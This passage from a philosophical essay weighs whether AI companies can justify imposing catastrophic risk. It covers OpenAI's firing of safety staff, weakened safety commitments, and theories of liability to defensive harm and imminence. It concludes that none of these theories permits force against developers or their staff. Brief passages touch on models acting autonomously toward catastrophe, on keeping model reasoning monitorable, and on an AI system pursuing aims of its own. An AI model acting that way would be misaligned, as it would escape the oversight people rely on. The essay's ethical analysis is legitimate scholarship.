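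OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its old records, because the breach might otherwise never have been discovered. The government was slow too, since its staff took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Still, OpenAI could easily have phoned a named official in August. Small incidents like this one are among the few pieces of real evidence about how AI might cause a large disaster, so reporting them late also slows everyone else's efforts to measure the danger.

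### Giving reasons that the people exposed could accept

Contractualists say that anyone who endangers people must be able to justify it to each of them. A consequentialist can support the same duty by arguing that a company will find it harder to act on bad reasons if it has to publish them.

A company could meet this obligation by publishing a statement before training a much more powerful model. In it, the company would estimate the danger, say who would gain and how much, and explain why a slower plan wouldn't do as well. A farmer in Malawi should be able to learn from the statement what he might gain or lose.

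The risk reports that developers now publish are narrower. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. Publishing the report was an advance because outsiders could read the reasoning and challenge it. But the report covered existing models, and Anthropic has published no comparable argument that building the far more powerful systems Hubinger fears would be worth the danger.

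Some reasons for imposing a risk of death would not justify it even if a company published them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people at AI companies are utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, and that some might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. Nobody could justify a risk of death to the farmer by pointing to the happiness of machines that would replace him. But the essay has little evidence about actual staff. It relies on one researcher's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior, and on who married or shared a house with whom. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also suggests that the US government should eventually block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies, but requiring companies to publish their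 reasons would be a better remedy.

### Letting outsiders check

Nobody can fairly judge a risk they expect to profit from. If a company alone decides how dangerous its work is, it also has the arbitrary power that Maheshwari and Nyholm call domination. An adequate check needs people who know enough to find problems, can see what the staff see, and don't lose their access when they report something unwelcome.

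OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Within three weeks, OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

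OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

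The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak said that a manager told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak did his best to follow them. Balesni was negotiating with other companies to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes before answering. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that senior people knew about the work. Wang says that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given that access for recruiting and asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive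 message, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with dangerous secrets has to punish carelessness with them, and it may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing more. But OpenAI wrote the rules, judged whether its staff had broken them, and announced the decision itself. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as a warning against leaving safety to the companies. The case supports that view even if OpenAI was entirely right, because nobody outside can confirm it. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence could have said whether OpenAI's reasons were sound without publishing any secrets.

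The three researchers also worry that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a pretext to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). METR's access a year from now will be better evidence than either side's statements.

### Promising to stop

A developer that says it will proceed only if the risk is acceptable must stop if the risk turns out to be unacceptable. Otherwise its testing has no effect on its decision. Each theory sets a limit on acceptable risk, though they disagree about where it lies. To make the promise credible, the company should state its conditions publicly, make them specific enough for outsiders to check, and let someone else decide whether it has met them.

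Companies have moved away from firm safety commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker policy of publishing regular risk reports and considering a delay if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to disclose any such adjustment publicly.

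Openly dropping a promise may be better than breaking it later. But if the danger comes from a race, people most need a developer's safeguards when its rivals have none, and these policies allow the developer to relax its safeguards in that situation.

### "If we stop, someone worse will carry on"

Anthropic explained the change by saying that the world might be less safe if careful developers paused while others pressed ahead. This is the industry's main defence, and people use it to make three different claims: that one company's work makes no difference, that it reduces the total risk, or that it is a lesser evil.

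A company's weakest defense is that it makes no difference because the harm would happen anyway. If two gunmen have each been hired to shoot the same man, the fact that one will fire does not justify the other in firing. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Without some principle like this, if five companies destroyed the world together, each could excuse itself by truthfully saying that it would have happened anyway.

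The claim is probably also false. One company's departure would free engineers and chips for its rivals, but it would also relieve some of the pressure to hurry. And if a successful company closed because it feared killing everyone, governments and its rivals' staff would surely notice. If there were only a one-in-1,000 chance that this would lead to an agreement that removed a 10% risk of extinction, closing would still save 820,000 lives in expectation.

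### When taking part lowers the total risk

Anthropic claims that it makes a difference for the better. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should think and behave, it calls its strategy "a calculated bet". It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. It also admits that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

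Suppose Anthropic, or some other careful company, is right, and its taking part lowers the total risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. It could do so in very different ways:

| | Risk from rivals | Risk from the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company stays out | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| It joins and adds a lot of risk | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| It joins and adds little risk | 8.9% | 0.1% | 9% |

A consequentialist thinks joining the race is better than staying out, and equally good in both cases, because it saves 82 million lives in expectation. But she also considers the company's other options. If it could lower the risk from its rivals to 8.5% by doing safety research and lobbying for regulation, without building powerful models itself, even she would think joining was a mistake.

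A rights theorist also looks at the third column. On this view, a company that adds 2% is responsible for 164 million expected deaths, and making its rivals less dangerous doesn't cancel them. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, relies on the same idea. Most people accept it about murder, since they think a gunman is not permitted to shoot Bob even if his aim is slightly worse than another gunman's.

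The comparison with Bob is not quite fair, because the company isn't trying to kill anyone and everyone's own chance of survival improves. A closer comparison is a town below a cracked dam, with a 10% chance of a flood that would drown everybody. An engineer can open a sluice that lowers the chance of a flood to 7% but creates a 2% chance of a landslide that would kill everybody. If there is no time to ask the residents, he may open it, since each of them is safer and none is sacrificed for the others, but if he has a week, he should ask them first. AI developers have had years to ask, and they stand to make a fortune from AI.

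A developer that admits it is infringing people's rights can still claim a lesser-evil justification, which holds that it may harm people who keep their rights because doing so prevents a much greater harm. This justification depends on how much risk the company adds and removes, not just on whether the total falls. If it adds 2% and takes 3% off its rivals' risk, it prevents only one and a half times as much harm as it threatens, and few people would accept killing two strangers to save three. If it adds 0.1% and takes off 1.1%, the total falls by the same amount, but the company prevents 11 times as much harm as it threatens, which is a much better case. The benefit to each person exposed may make a lower ratio acceptable.

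Someone who harms others to avoid a greater evil still owes them something. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. He acts permissibly, but he owes the owner for the damage. Similarly, a developer that endangers people to protect them from its rivals owes them an account of what it is doing and its best efforts to end the emergency. It should publicly offer to stop if its rivals do, help design ways to verify that they have stopped, and support laws that bind itself. It would lose little by making this offer if its rivals really are the reason it carries on. If a company opposed every such measure, we would have good reason to think that it simply wanted to win.

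### What would show that taking part helps

Nobody can observe what the world would have been like without Anthropic. But some facts would make its claim more or less likely.

Anthropic's best evidence is that other companies have copied its safety practices. It published its policy on when to pause in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within nine months. We would need to know whether they would have done so anyway, and whether the frameworks made their models safer. If rivals do follow Anthropic's example, they may also weaken their commitments now that Anthropic has weakened its own.

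But a successful competitor also attracts investment to the industry and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Internal records could show whether OpenAI or Google shortened their testing or launched earlier because of a new Claude model. The harm from losing even a few weeks of safety testing could outweigh the benefit of a useful research paper.

The argument that others will build AI anyway, so a more responsible developer should build it first, has a history that is not encouraging. In 2015 Altman told Elon Musk in an email that people would almost certainly go on developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group of its former staff founded Anthropic with a greater emphasis on safety. Each new company may have been more careful than the last, but together they turned a field that Google dominated into a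 race.

Errors in estimating the danger could produce this result even if everyone was honest. Suppose ten groups consider starting an AI company, and each new company would in fact make the world slightly more dangerous. Their estimates of the danger will vary, and the groups that underestimate it will be the ones that go ahead. The founders of AI companies will therefore tend to have been too optimistic about their own effect.

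A company that wanted to be believed could say now what would change its mind. For example, it could promise to stop developing frontier models if independent reviewers found, two years in a row, that it had sped up its rivals more than it had made them safer. Reviewers might well disagree about the answer, but at present a developer can interpret any turn of events as a reason to continue.

### Who shares the responsibility

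People who create a danger together are each responsible for all of the harm it causes. If five people push an occupied car off a cliff, each is responsible for all the deaths, not for a fifth of them. How much blame each deserves depends on what she did, what she knew and how easily she could have refused.

Founders and chief executives of AI companies bear the most responsibility, because they choose how fast to develop AI, hear their own staff's warnings, and are rich enough to quit. Large investors bear nearly as much, since they can make their funding conditional on safety. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in a technology company has little influence over what the company does.

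An employee's responsibility depends on their job. A researcher who makes models more powerful contributes more to the risk than a lawyer or a cook. Those who work only on safety may lower the risk, although they also make the company's products easier to sell and its plans easier to defend.

Only governments can answer the companies' excuse that rivals would carry on without them, because a law can stop every company in a country at once. Governments can still say that other countries would carry on, but unlike companies, they can negotiate with those countries. The members of Congress who wrote to Altman called for hearings and federal guardrails, and according to Information Age, the Medicare breach has given Australia's government more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. A government that leaves companies to police themselves shares the blame for what they miss, but the companies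 are still responsible even where no law restrains them.

The public bears a small share of the responsibility for the risk. One person's subscription adds almost nothing to a company's income, and most users know much less about the danger than the people who sell them the product.

### Resigning, staying and stigma

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who hates chemical and biological weapons but needs work and is offered a post in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will make faster progress. A utilitarian will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice overlooks that George would spend his days on a project he thinks is wrong, and that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do.

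Those who think that AI staff should resign can agree with Williams, but they also expect resignations to do some good. A company can replace a respected worker more easily than it can repair the damage when she explains in public why she left. People also find it easier to believe someone who has given something up to express her opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that he gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI soon dropped such agreements. Coxon's resignation led two of Anthropic's safety leaders to state their own fears in public.

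The case for staying at an AI company is that someone has to notice when things go wrong. Korbak and colleagues write that safety staff see risks before anyone else, and call researchers inside the company "a frontline defense". If all the worried employees resigned, only those who weren't worried would be left. Staff can also press for change together, as when 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

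Their dismissal also shows that this kind of influence lasts only as long as the employer allows it. In 2024 current and former staff at several companies asked for a "right to warn" in a letter reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public when other channels fail. Staying at a company is much easier to defend if it meets these requests.

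An employee can also easily stay for bad reasons, because high pay, interesting work and loyalty to friends make it tempting to believe she is doing good from within. She could guard against this by writing down what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model over its safety team's objections, and giving the list to a friend who works elsewhere. This advice fits safety researchers best. Someone whose job is to make models more powerful can't say she stays to hold the company back unless she has real influence over how it uses her work.

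Some critics want to make it shameful to work at AI companies. They argue that moral judgements apply to people, not just to industries or incentives, and that nobody will believe someone who warns about the end of the world but stays friendly with the people bringing it about. Campaigners against the slave trade and the tobacco industry also used shame. Stigma could make it harder for AI companies to recruit. These critics would welcome back anyone who quit and spoke out.

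Shame works mainly on people with a conscience, so it may drive out the most worried researchers and leave the others more united against their critics. It can also be badly unjust. Some critics have compared AI staff with Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Eichmann meant his victims to die, whereas most AI researchers hope to do good and many are trying to prevent the disaster. Such comparisons also make the people critics most need to persuade stop listening.

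It seems fairer to condemn the work than the person, and to blame a chief executive more than a junior engineer. Nobody has measured whether stigma would slow AI development or only make its builders more defensive, so critics have reason to be cautious about using it. But an employee who believes her project may kill everyone can hardly complain when others ask, even angrily, why she still works on it.

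## When imposing a risk makes someone liable to defensive harm

Someone is liable to defensive harm when, because of what she has done, she lacks her usual right against being harmed to stop a threat. People can share responsibility for a danger, and deserve harsh criticism for it, without losing any of their rights against being attacked. Almost everyone agrees that a murderer in the middle of an attack is liable. Philosophers disagree about people who only take risks, and have argued about them mostly through examples involving cars.

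### Losing a right and having it overridden

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), revised in September 2026, begins with two killings that may both be permissible. In one, a jealous man is trying to murder someone, who can save himself only by throwing a grenade at his attacker. In the other, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer diverts it onto a side track, where it kills a workman.

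The attacker is liable to defensive harm, so the man he attacks doesn't wrong him by defending himself and owes him no compensation, and the attacker may not fight back. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, so the engineer needs a lesser-evil justification for killing him. That is harder to get, because the good she does must be much greater than the harm. Saving five people may be enough, but saving two probably isn't. Many people also think she would owe compensation for his death. The numbers don't matter in this way when the people killed are culpable attackers. *Culpable Aggression* (Ferzan 2012) says that a defender may kill as many of them as he needs to.

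Being liable to defensive harm is different from deserving it. If someone deserves to suffer, there is a reason to make him suffer even when it helps nobody. Someone who is liable to defensive harm may be harmed only to avert a threat, and only in proportion to that threat. A woman who is about to slap a guest for spilling juice on her carpet has no complaint if the guest pushes her away, but the guest may not use a flamethrower, even if nothing else would stop the slap.

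Liability to defensive harm never makes force permissible by itself. The force must also be necessary and proportionate, and the threat must normally be imminent. None of the theories below permits anyone to attack an AI developer or its staff, even if it implies that some of them have lost part of their protection against harm.

### Four verdicts on one driver

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) presents the standard test case. A woman keeps her car in good condition and always drives carefully. One evening, as she drives to the cinema, a freak event sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian. He will die unless he blows up the car, which would kill her. The question is whether she is liable to defensive harm.

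On the culpability account, a driver who endangers someone through no fault of her own is not liable to defensive harm. Ferzan holds that people lose their right not to be harmed in defense only if they purposely, knowingly or recklessly threaten someone, without justification or excuse. The usual objection is that this protects too many people. Suppose the wind blows a man down a well and you are trapped at the bottom. He will land on you, which will save him but crush you. Many people think you may kill him to save yourself, even though he is blameless.

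Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account permits this. She holds that the falling man, like the driver, will violate your right not to be killed unless you stop him, and therefore lacks a right not to be killed by you. Critics reply that a falling stone would then violate rights too. Thomson's defenders can answer that only moral agents have duties, and that people sometimes fail in their duties through no choice of their own, for instance by forgetting a promise. A stronger objection concerns people who are merely in the way. On Thomson's account agency doesn't matter, so if a man who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire loses his right, a man who blocks it innocently should lose his too. Yet Thomson thinks you may not harm the innocent man.

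McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend the responsibility account, which lies between these two. A person is liable to defensive harm if she is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, even if she is not to blame for it. Otsuka requires that she be of sound mind, control her actions and know that what she is doing is dangerous. The driver meets these conditions because she chose to drive for her own ends, knowing there was a tiny chance she would kill someone. Either she or the person she threatens must now die, and McMahan thinks it fairer that she should, because she chose to take the risk. The falling man made no such choice, and neither did a man who makes a phone call without knowing that a terrorist has wired his phone to a bomb, so on this account neither man is liable.

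McMahan concedes that the difference between driver and pedestrian is "of comparatively slight moral significance". His critics think the difference is far too slight to justify killing the driver. Seth Lazar adds that the pedestrian also made a choice, since he could foresee that walking beside a road might expose him to an out-of-control car, so it might be fairer to toss a coin between them.

On Jonathan Quong's moral status account, attackers lose their rights because they treat their victims as if the victims had none (Lang 2022, *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account*). Suppose a householder lunges with a knife at a stranded motorist, mistaking him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer. The householder is blameless but liable to defensive harm, since he acts as though an innocent man had lost his right to life. A careful driver who endangers a pedestrian does not make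 this mistake, because careful driving brings everyone such large benefits at such low risk that, on Quong's view, nobody has a right that others refrain from it. Quong still allows the pedestrian to defend himself, because people may give their own lives extra weight, but then the driver may fight back.

Otsuka objects that Quong can't separate the two cases. If it is unreasonable to demand that careful people stop driving, it is surely also unreasonable to demand that a householder not defend himself against a man who, on all the evidence, is a killer. David Clark thinks Quong's account is too narrow, because a foreman who blows up a building he wrongly believes is empty doesn't deny anybody's rights, yet his mistake could still make him liable to defensive harm.

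| Is this person liable to defensive harm? | Careful driver | Man falling down the well | Mistaken householder | Man with the rigged phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Ferzan) | no | no | no | no |
| Causal (Thomson) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Moral status (Quong) | no | no | yes | no |

McMahan admits that most people have only weak intuitions about the driver, and says this is exactly the kind of case in which we need a theory to guide us. That is reasonable, but it means the case gives us little evidence about which theory is right.

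### Whether taking a permissible risk is enough

The responsibility account needs a sense of "foreseeable" in which the driver could foresee the danger and people like the man with the phone could not. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, first asks whether there is one. She compares the driver with a homeowner whose light switch, through a series of coincidences, will set off a lightning flash that kills his neighbour. Neither could foresee the harm if "foreseeable" means unsurprising, and both could if it means conceivable. A numerical threshold doesn't help much, because the size of a risk depends on which group we compare someone with. For example, the risk from an experienced owner walking a gentle dog may differ from the risk from dog-walkers in general.

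Burri's solution is to call an activity foreseeably risk-imposing if we may do it only while taking certain precautions. Drivers must watch their speed and stay sober, but switching on a light requires no precautions, so defenders of the responsibility account can distinguish the two cases after all. On this test, building a frontier AI model is foreseeably risk-imposing, because developers have duties to test their models and guard against misuse.

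But Burri doesn't think that this difference makes the driver liable to defensive harm. She mainly objects to the account's reason for holding the driver liable, that it is fair for people to bear the results of their own gambles. Suppose that walking is painful for the driver, while the pedestrian loves to walk and doesn't need a car. The driver then had no comparable safe option, so it is much less clear that she should bear the result of her gamble. Or suppose that everyone in a town drives equally often. The pedestrian can hardly complain that the driver gambled, since he takes the same gamble just as often.

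Burri concludes that the appeal to fairness works only under five conditions. People must have equal opportunities, be able to avoid the gamble without an unreasonable burden, and know in advance that they will have to bear its burdens. There must also be an independent reason for making them bear those burdens, and the risks must not be reciprocal. These conditions are rarely all met. Since most of us don't think a person's right to life depends on how just her society is, Burri suggests that liability depends on culpability after all.

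Helen Frowe defends the opposite verdict in her 2022 reply to Quong. She denies that the benefits of driving in general can justify one trip to the cinema. A surgeon who needs a light to save a life may switch it on despite a 1% chance of moderately burning someone, but that doesn't justify a man who takes the same risk to light his hallway. Similarly, if a drive, a horse ride and an afternoon's hunting each carry a one-in-100,000 risk of killing a passer-by and give the same amount of pleasure, they are equally justified, even though lorries deliver food and horses mostly don't.

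On Frowe's view, such outings are permissible because the person taking the risk is willing to bear any harm that results. If a man's brakes fail and he hits his neighbour's fence, he owes her for the fence even though he wasn't at fault, and she would have been permitted to damage his car to stop it. Likewise, the driver may not shift the harm from her evening out onto the pedestrian by killing him, so she may not fight back if he defends himself.

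Frowe's argument undermines a company's defense of a dangerous project if the company cites the benefits of AI in general. The benefits of a program that reads X-rays can't justify an attempt to build a superintelligence. Nor can a company bear the costs of mass death, as the arithmetic of compensation shows. Burri's argument covers only people who take risks permissibly, so it protects developers less than it first seems to. Some of the conditions for liability hold for AI anyway, since a farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk in return and a well-paid engineer can easily find other work.

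Frowe, however, argues that imposing a risk doesn't by itself make someone liable to defensive harm. The person is liable only if the risk will otherwise result in unjust harm. A pedestrian may harm a driver in self-defence only once the car is almost certain to hit him, and not to stop the driver from setting out.

### A car out of control and a project that might go wrong

The driver is already about to harm someone, while an AI developer is still imposing a risk of harm, as the driver was when she set out. If AI is as dangerous as some of its builders think, the developer's risk is far higher than hers was, but a higher risk is still not a harm already under way.

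On a fact-relative view, liability depends on what the project will actually do. If it will never kill anybody, its developers pose no threat of death and are not liable to defensive harm, however alarming the odds looked. Even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% must think it far more likely that the project will kill nobody. If five companies are equally likely to cause the catastrophe, each has only a 2% chance of doing so, and a person who treated one company's staff as liable to defensive harm would be wrong 98 times in 100.

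McMahan supports this view with a variation on his case. The careful driver's car veers towards another driver, who took the same risk by setting out that evening. Most people think only the driver whose car is out of control is liable to defensive harm. McMahan concludes that merely imposing a risk is not sufficient for liability, and that a person must be causally responsible for an actual threat.

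An evidence-relative view seems to avoid this dependence on luck. A bystander who knocks down the man playing Russian roulette on his housemate doesn't seem to wrong the man, even if the chamber turns out to be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a firing squad of five in which only one rifle holds real bullets and none of the riflemen knows which. If the prisoner can escape by shooting any of them, shooting one whose rifle holds blanks seems hardly worse than shooting the one with real bullets. In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) argues more subtly that people who merely seem to be attacking, such as a bluffer with an unloaded gun, keep their right not to be harmed but lose some of its usual benefits, such as the standing to complain.

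These examples don't carry over to AI developers. The riflemen are trying to kill someone, and the bluffer wants his victim to think that he is. On Ferzan's account, bluffers are liable too if they know how their conduct may look and have no justification for it. An employee who warns the public that AI may be deadly isn't bluffing, and has an excellent reason to speak. It would be perverse if people became liable to defensive harm by being honest about a danger when they could have avoided liability by staying silent.

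Evidence-relative views also don't excuse every frightened person. Bolinger argues that some mistakes in self-defence don't violate the apparent attacker's rights, because people are entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of unjust harm. Which mistakes count depends partly on shared social signals. Pointing a gun at somebody's head signals an attack, but going to work at a software company doesn't, so people who work at one can fairly expect that no one will treat them as attackers. Ferzan's view is stricter in one respect because, as McMahan points out, it requires the target to actually be culpable. On this view, a defender's reasonable belief is not enough, and violence against an innocent person is at best excused.

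A passage in McMahan's chapter on preventive war, *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, comes closest to supporting the opposite view. He imagines a man who is considering whether to commit a murder, which raises the victim's risk from almost zero to 10%. If the only chance to intervene is now, McMahan asks, why should an innocent person have to bear that risk to spare the man who wrongfully created it? Some estimates of the danger from AI are also 10%, but the cases have little else in common. The man is contemplating murder, which is itself wrong. McMahan stipulates that the 10% is an objective chance, whereas the estimates for AI are degrees of belief that nobody can check. He also stipulates that there is no other way to prevent the murder. He calls such reflections idle in practice, since we can't detect a bare intention and usually have other means of preventing a killing.

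He adds that a high risk that someone will pose a threat in future seems insufficient to make her liable to preventive attack. She must also have made a choice that foreseeably risked her becoming a threat. His example is a peacetime soldier who chose to enlist and will probably fight if ordered to, while his government secretly plans an unjust war. An AI researcher has also chosen her employer, but she can resign at any time and her employers hope that nobody will die, whereas the soldier has promised to obey orders to kill and his leaders intend to give them.

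A risk can nevertheless justify milder measures long before it leads to harm. If a drunk man is walking towards his car, a friend may take his keys and the police may stop him from driving, but nobody may shoot him. In *Danger*, Alexander and Ferzan argue that responsible but dangerous people can become liable to preventive restrictions on their liberty before they have done anything culpable. Licences, inspections and court orders restrict a developer's activities without injuring anybody. It is much easier to show that a company has lost its claim to operate unsupervised than to show that any of its employees has lost the right not to be harmed.

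### Many hands, and agents in between

Even if a catastrophe were under way, it would be hard to say who was responsible enough for it to be liable to defensive harm. Thousands of people build a frontier model, and most contribute very little. Several writers argue that civilians in an unjust war usually contribute too little to the threats it poses to be liable to defensive killing.

The Bathtub case suggests that small contributions can be enough to make someone liable. A villain holds a woman down in a bath and offers $20 to anyone who helps drown her. A hundred and ten people each pour in a litre of water, though 100 litres would be enough. No single helper makes a difference, but it seems she may kill one of them if that is her only means of escape. I think the case is persuasive mainly because each helper can see a woman being drowned and joins in for money. An engineer who improves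 the cooling in a data centre, and hopes the model will help cure diseases, is much more like the civilian.

People can also be implicated without contributing anything. Saba Bazargan argues that a bank robber who falls asleep on lookout duty while his gang threatens to kill a witness can be liable to defensive harm, because he intends to do his part in the robbery. But robbing a bank is a crime from the start, and whether the argument extends to a cook at an AI company depends on whether building AI is wrong in itself, which is the point in dispute.

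Developers may also only enable a harm that someone else causes, as when a terrorist uses their model to design a virus. Some philosophers think that only the person who directly poses a threat is liable to defensive killing. That seems too narrow if one woman makes arrows, another dips them in poison and a man fires them at you, so defenders of the view make an exception for people who are working together. The exception doesn't cover developers who aren't working with the terrorist, and who may have spent a great deal trying to stop him.

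A more moderate view is that enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it. If a gangster threatens to kill you unless you obey him, you may not shoot a stranger for him, but many people think you may tell him the code to the safe that holds his gun, even though he will then shoot the stranger. This difference probably doesn't justify a company in releasing a dangerous model for profit, since nobody was threatening the company.

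In the disaster that AI developers worry about most, the AI system itself would be the agent between the developers and the deaths. McMahan discusses a murderer's mother who knew, when she had her child, that there was a tiny chance he would grow up to kill. She isn't liable to defensive harm, because her act doesn't cause his crimes in the right way. An official who provides bad legal arguments for torture may be liable, because his arguments help lead the torturer to act. McMahan doesn't say exactly which causal connections count.

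If an AI system is only a complicated machine, its developer resembles the driver, who set a dangerous object moving and lost control of it. If the system is a responsible agent with aims of its own, the developer is a little more like the mother, though this comparison is too generous to the developer. A developer shapes a system's aims through training far more directly than any parent shapes a child's, and can know in advance that the training methods are unreliable.

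### Developers who believe they are reducing the danger

Many developers say they are making the world safer by staying ahead of less careful rivals. If they are right, they may have a lesser-evil justification, like the engineer who opens the sluice at the cracked dam. Philosophers disagree about whether a justified threatener can be liable to defensive harm.

McMahan imagines a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military target. The explosion will kill some innocent civilians just across the border, but the raid is important enough to justify this. McMahan holds that justification defeats liability to defensive harm, so the pilot keeps his right not to be attacked. Uwe Steinhoff and others disagree, pointing out that we owe compensation to people whose rights we justifiably infringe, which suggests that those people may also resist. But a right to compensation does not always come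 with a right to resist. A homeowner can claim compensation when the state demolishes her house for a road, but she may not fight off the builders.

Even if the pilot keeps his right, the civilians might be allowed to defend themselves. In 2005 McMahan thought they were permitted to shoot him down, and he was permitted to kill them first to stop them. McMahan later argued that a workman in the path of a diverted trolley may not kill the engineer, though he may harmlessly jam the switch. Frowe thinks the workman may not even jam the switch if that would prevent the rescue of the five. Her view seems especially plausible for a developer who actually lowers everyone's risk. Anyone who stopped that developer by force would put everyone in greater danger, including the people they meant to protect.

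Many people in the industry say they believe that their company lowers the risk. The harder case is a developer who sincerely believes this and is wrong. McMahan says that only a fact-relative justification protects people from liability, so if the catastrophe was coming, her good faith would not be enough. On Ferzan's account, she isn't culpable if she has a valid excuse, which will depend on how carefully she examined such a convenient belief. According to Clark, Quong's account implies that she isn't liable to defensive harm, because someone who thinks she is choosing the lesser evil doesn't deny that the people she endangers have rights. Clark considers this a defect in the account.

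The four accounts would come closest to agreeing about an executive who thought her project would probably kill people, didn't believe it made anyone safer, and continued for the money. If the project really was going to kill people, all four could count her as liable to defensive harm, though whether anyone could permissibly use force would be a separate question. Few people, if any, fit that description, and outsiders can't directly observe an executive's beliefs and motives to check.

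The liability of most developers and their staff is much less clear. They contribute a little to a danger that may never materialise, through systems or customers they don't fully control, and they often believe they are helping. The theories differ on how much each of these facts matters, and several of the facts are unknown. Anyone who claimed that a particular employee was liable to defensive harm would have to settle disputes that philosophers have not settled, and know what the employee believes and what her work will eventually cause.

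## Why remote and uncertain threats fail the imminence condition

Even when a person is liable to defensive harm, the law permits force against him only if the threat is imminent, meaning that somebody is about to carry it out. Most moral philosophers agree in ordinary cases. A man who learns that his neighbour plans to kill him next spring may call the police, but he may not shoot the neighbour now. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to be more distant than the neighbour's attack, and nobody is planning it.

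### What counts as imminent

American states word the imminence condition differently, as Fritz Allhoff explains in *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019). In Illinois, a person may use deadly force if he reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent "imminent death or great bodily harm". The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that several states have followed, requires only that force be "immediately necessary" against violence that the defender expects "on the present occasion". Its drafters avoided the word "imminent" so that someone could stop an attacker who was leaving to fetch reinforcements. But an occasion lasts for minutes or hours, so even this looser wording would not cover a danger that may arise in the 2030s.

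States have a similar rule for war. In 1837 British forces seized and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers were using to supply Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use his formula to distinguish pre-emptive war, against an attack that is about to come, from preventive war, against a threat that may form later. Israel called its 1967 strike on Egypt's airfields pre-emptive because Egypt had massed forces on the border. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor was preventive, and far fewer people defend preventive wars. The danger from AI clearly fails Webster's test because people have had years to deliberate about it.

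Imminence is a matter of time, not of probability. An Alaskan fisherman named Ha learned this in 1995, when he appealed against his murder conviction. A workmate had attacked him and threatened to kill him, and the next morning Ha found the man coming back from the grocery store and shot him in the back. The appeal court accepted that Ha might reasonably have expected to be killed some day, but held that "inevitable" harm is not the same as "imminent" harm. A threat can be certain and distant, or immediate and unlikely:

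| Threat | When the attack would come | How likely the harm is | Imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man swings an axe at your head | now | almost certain | yes |
| A man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate | now | one in six | yes |
| A kidnapper will kill his captive in a month | in a month | certain | no |
| AI catastrophe | years from now, if ever, with no fixed moment of attack | disputed, from effectively zero to over 50% | no |

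A danger that is large over a decade can be very small on any given day. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is a risk of about one in 35,000 per day. AI also lacks a fixed moment of attack. The kidnapper's captive will know when the last day has come, but nobody can say which training run, if any, would be fatal.

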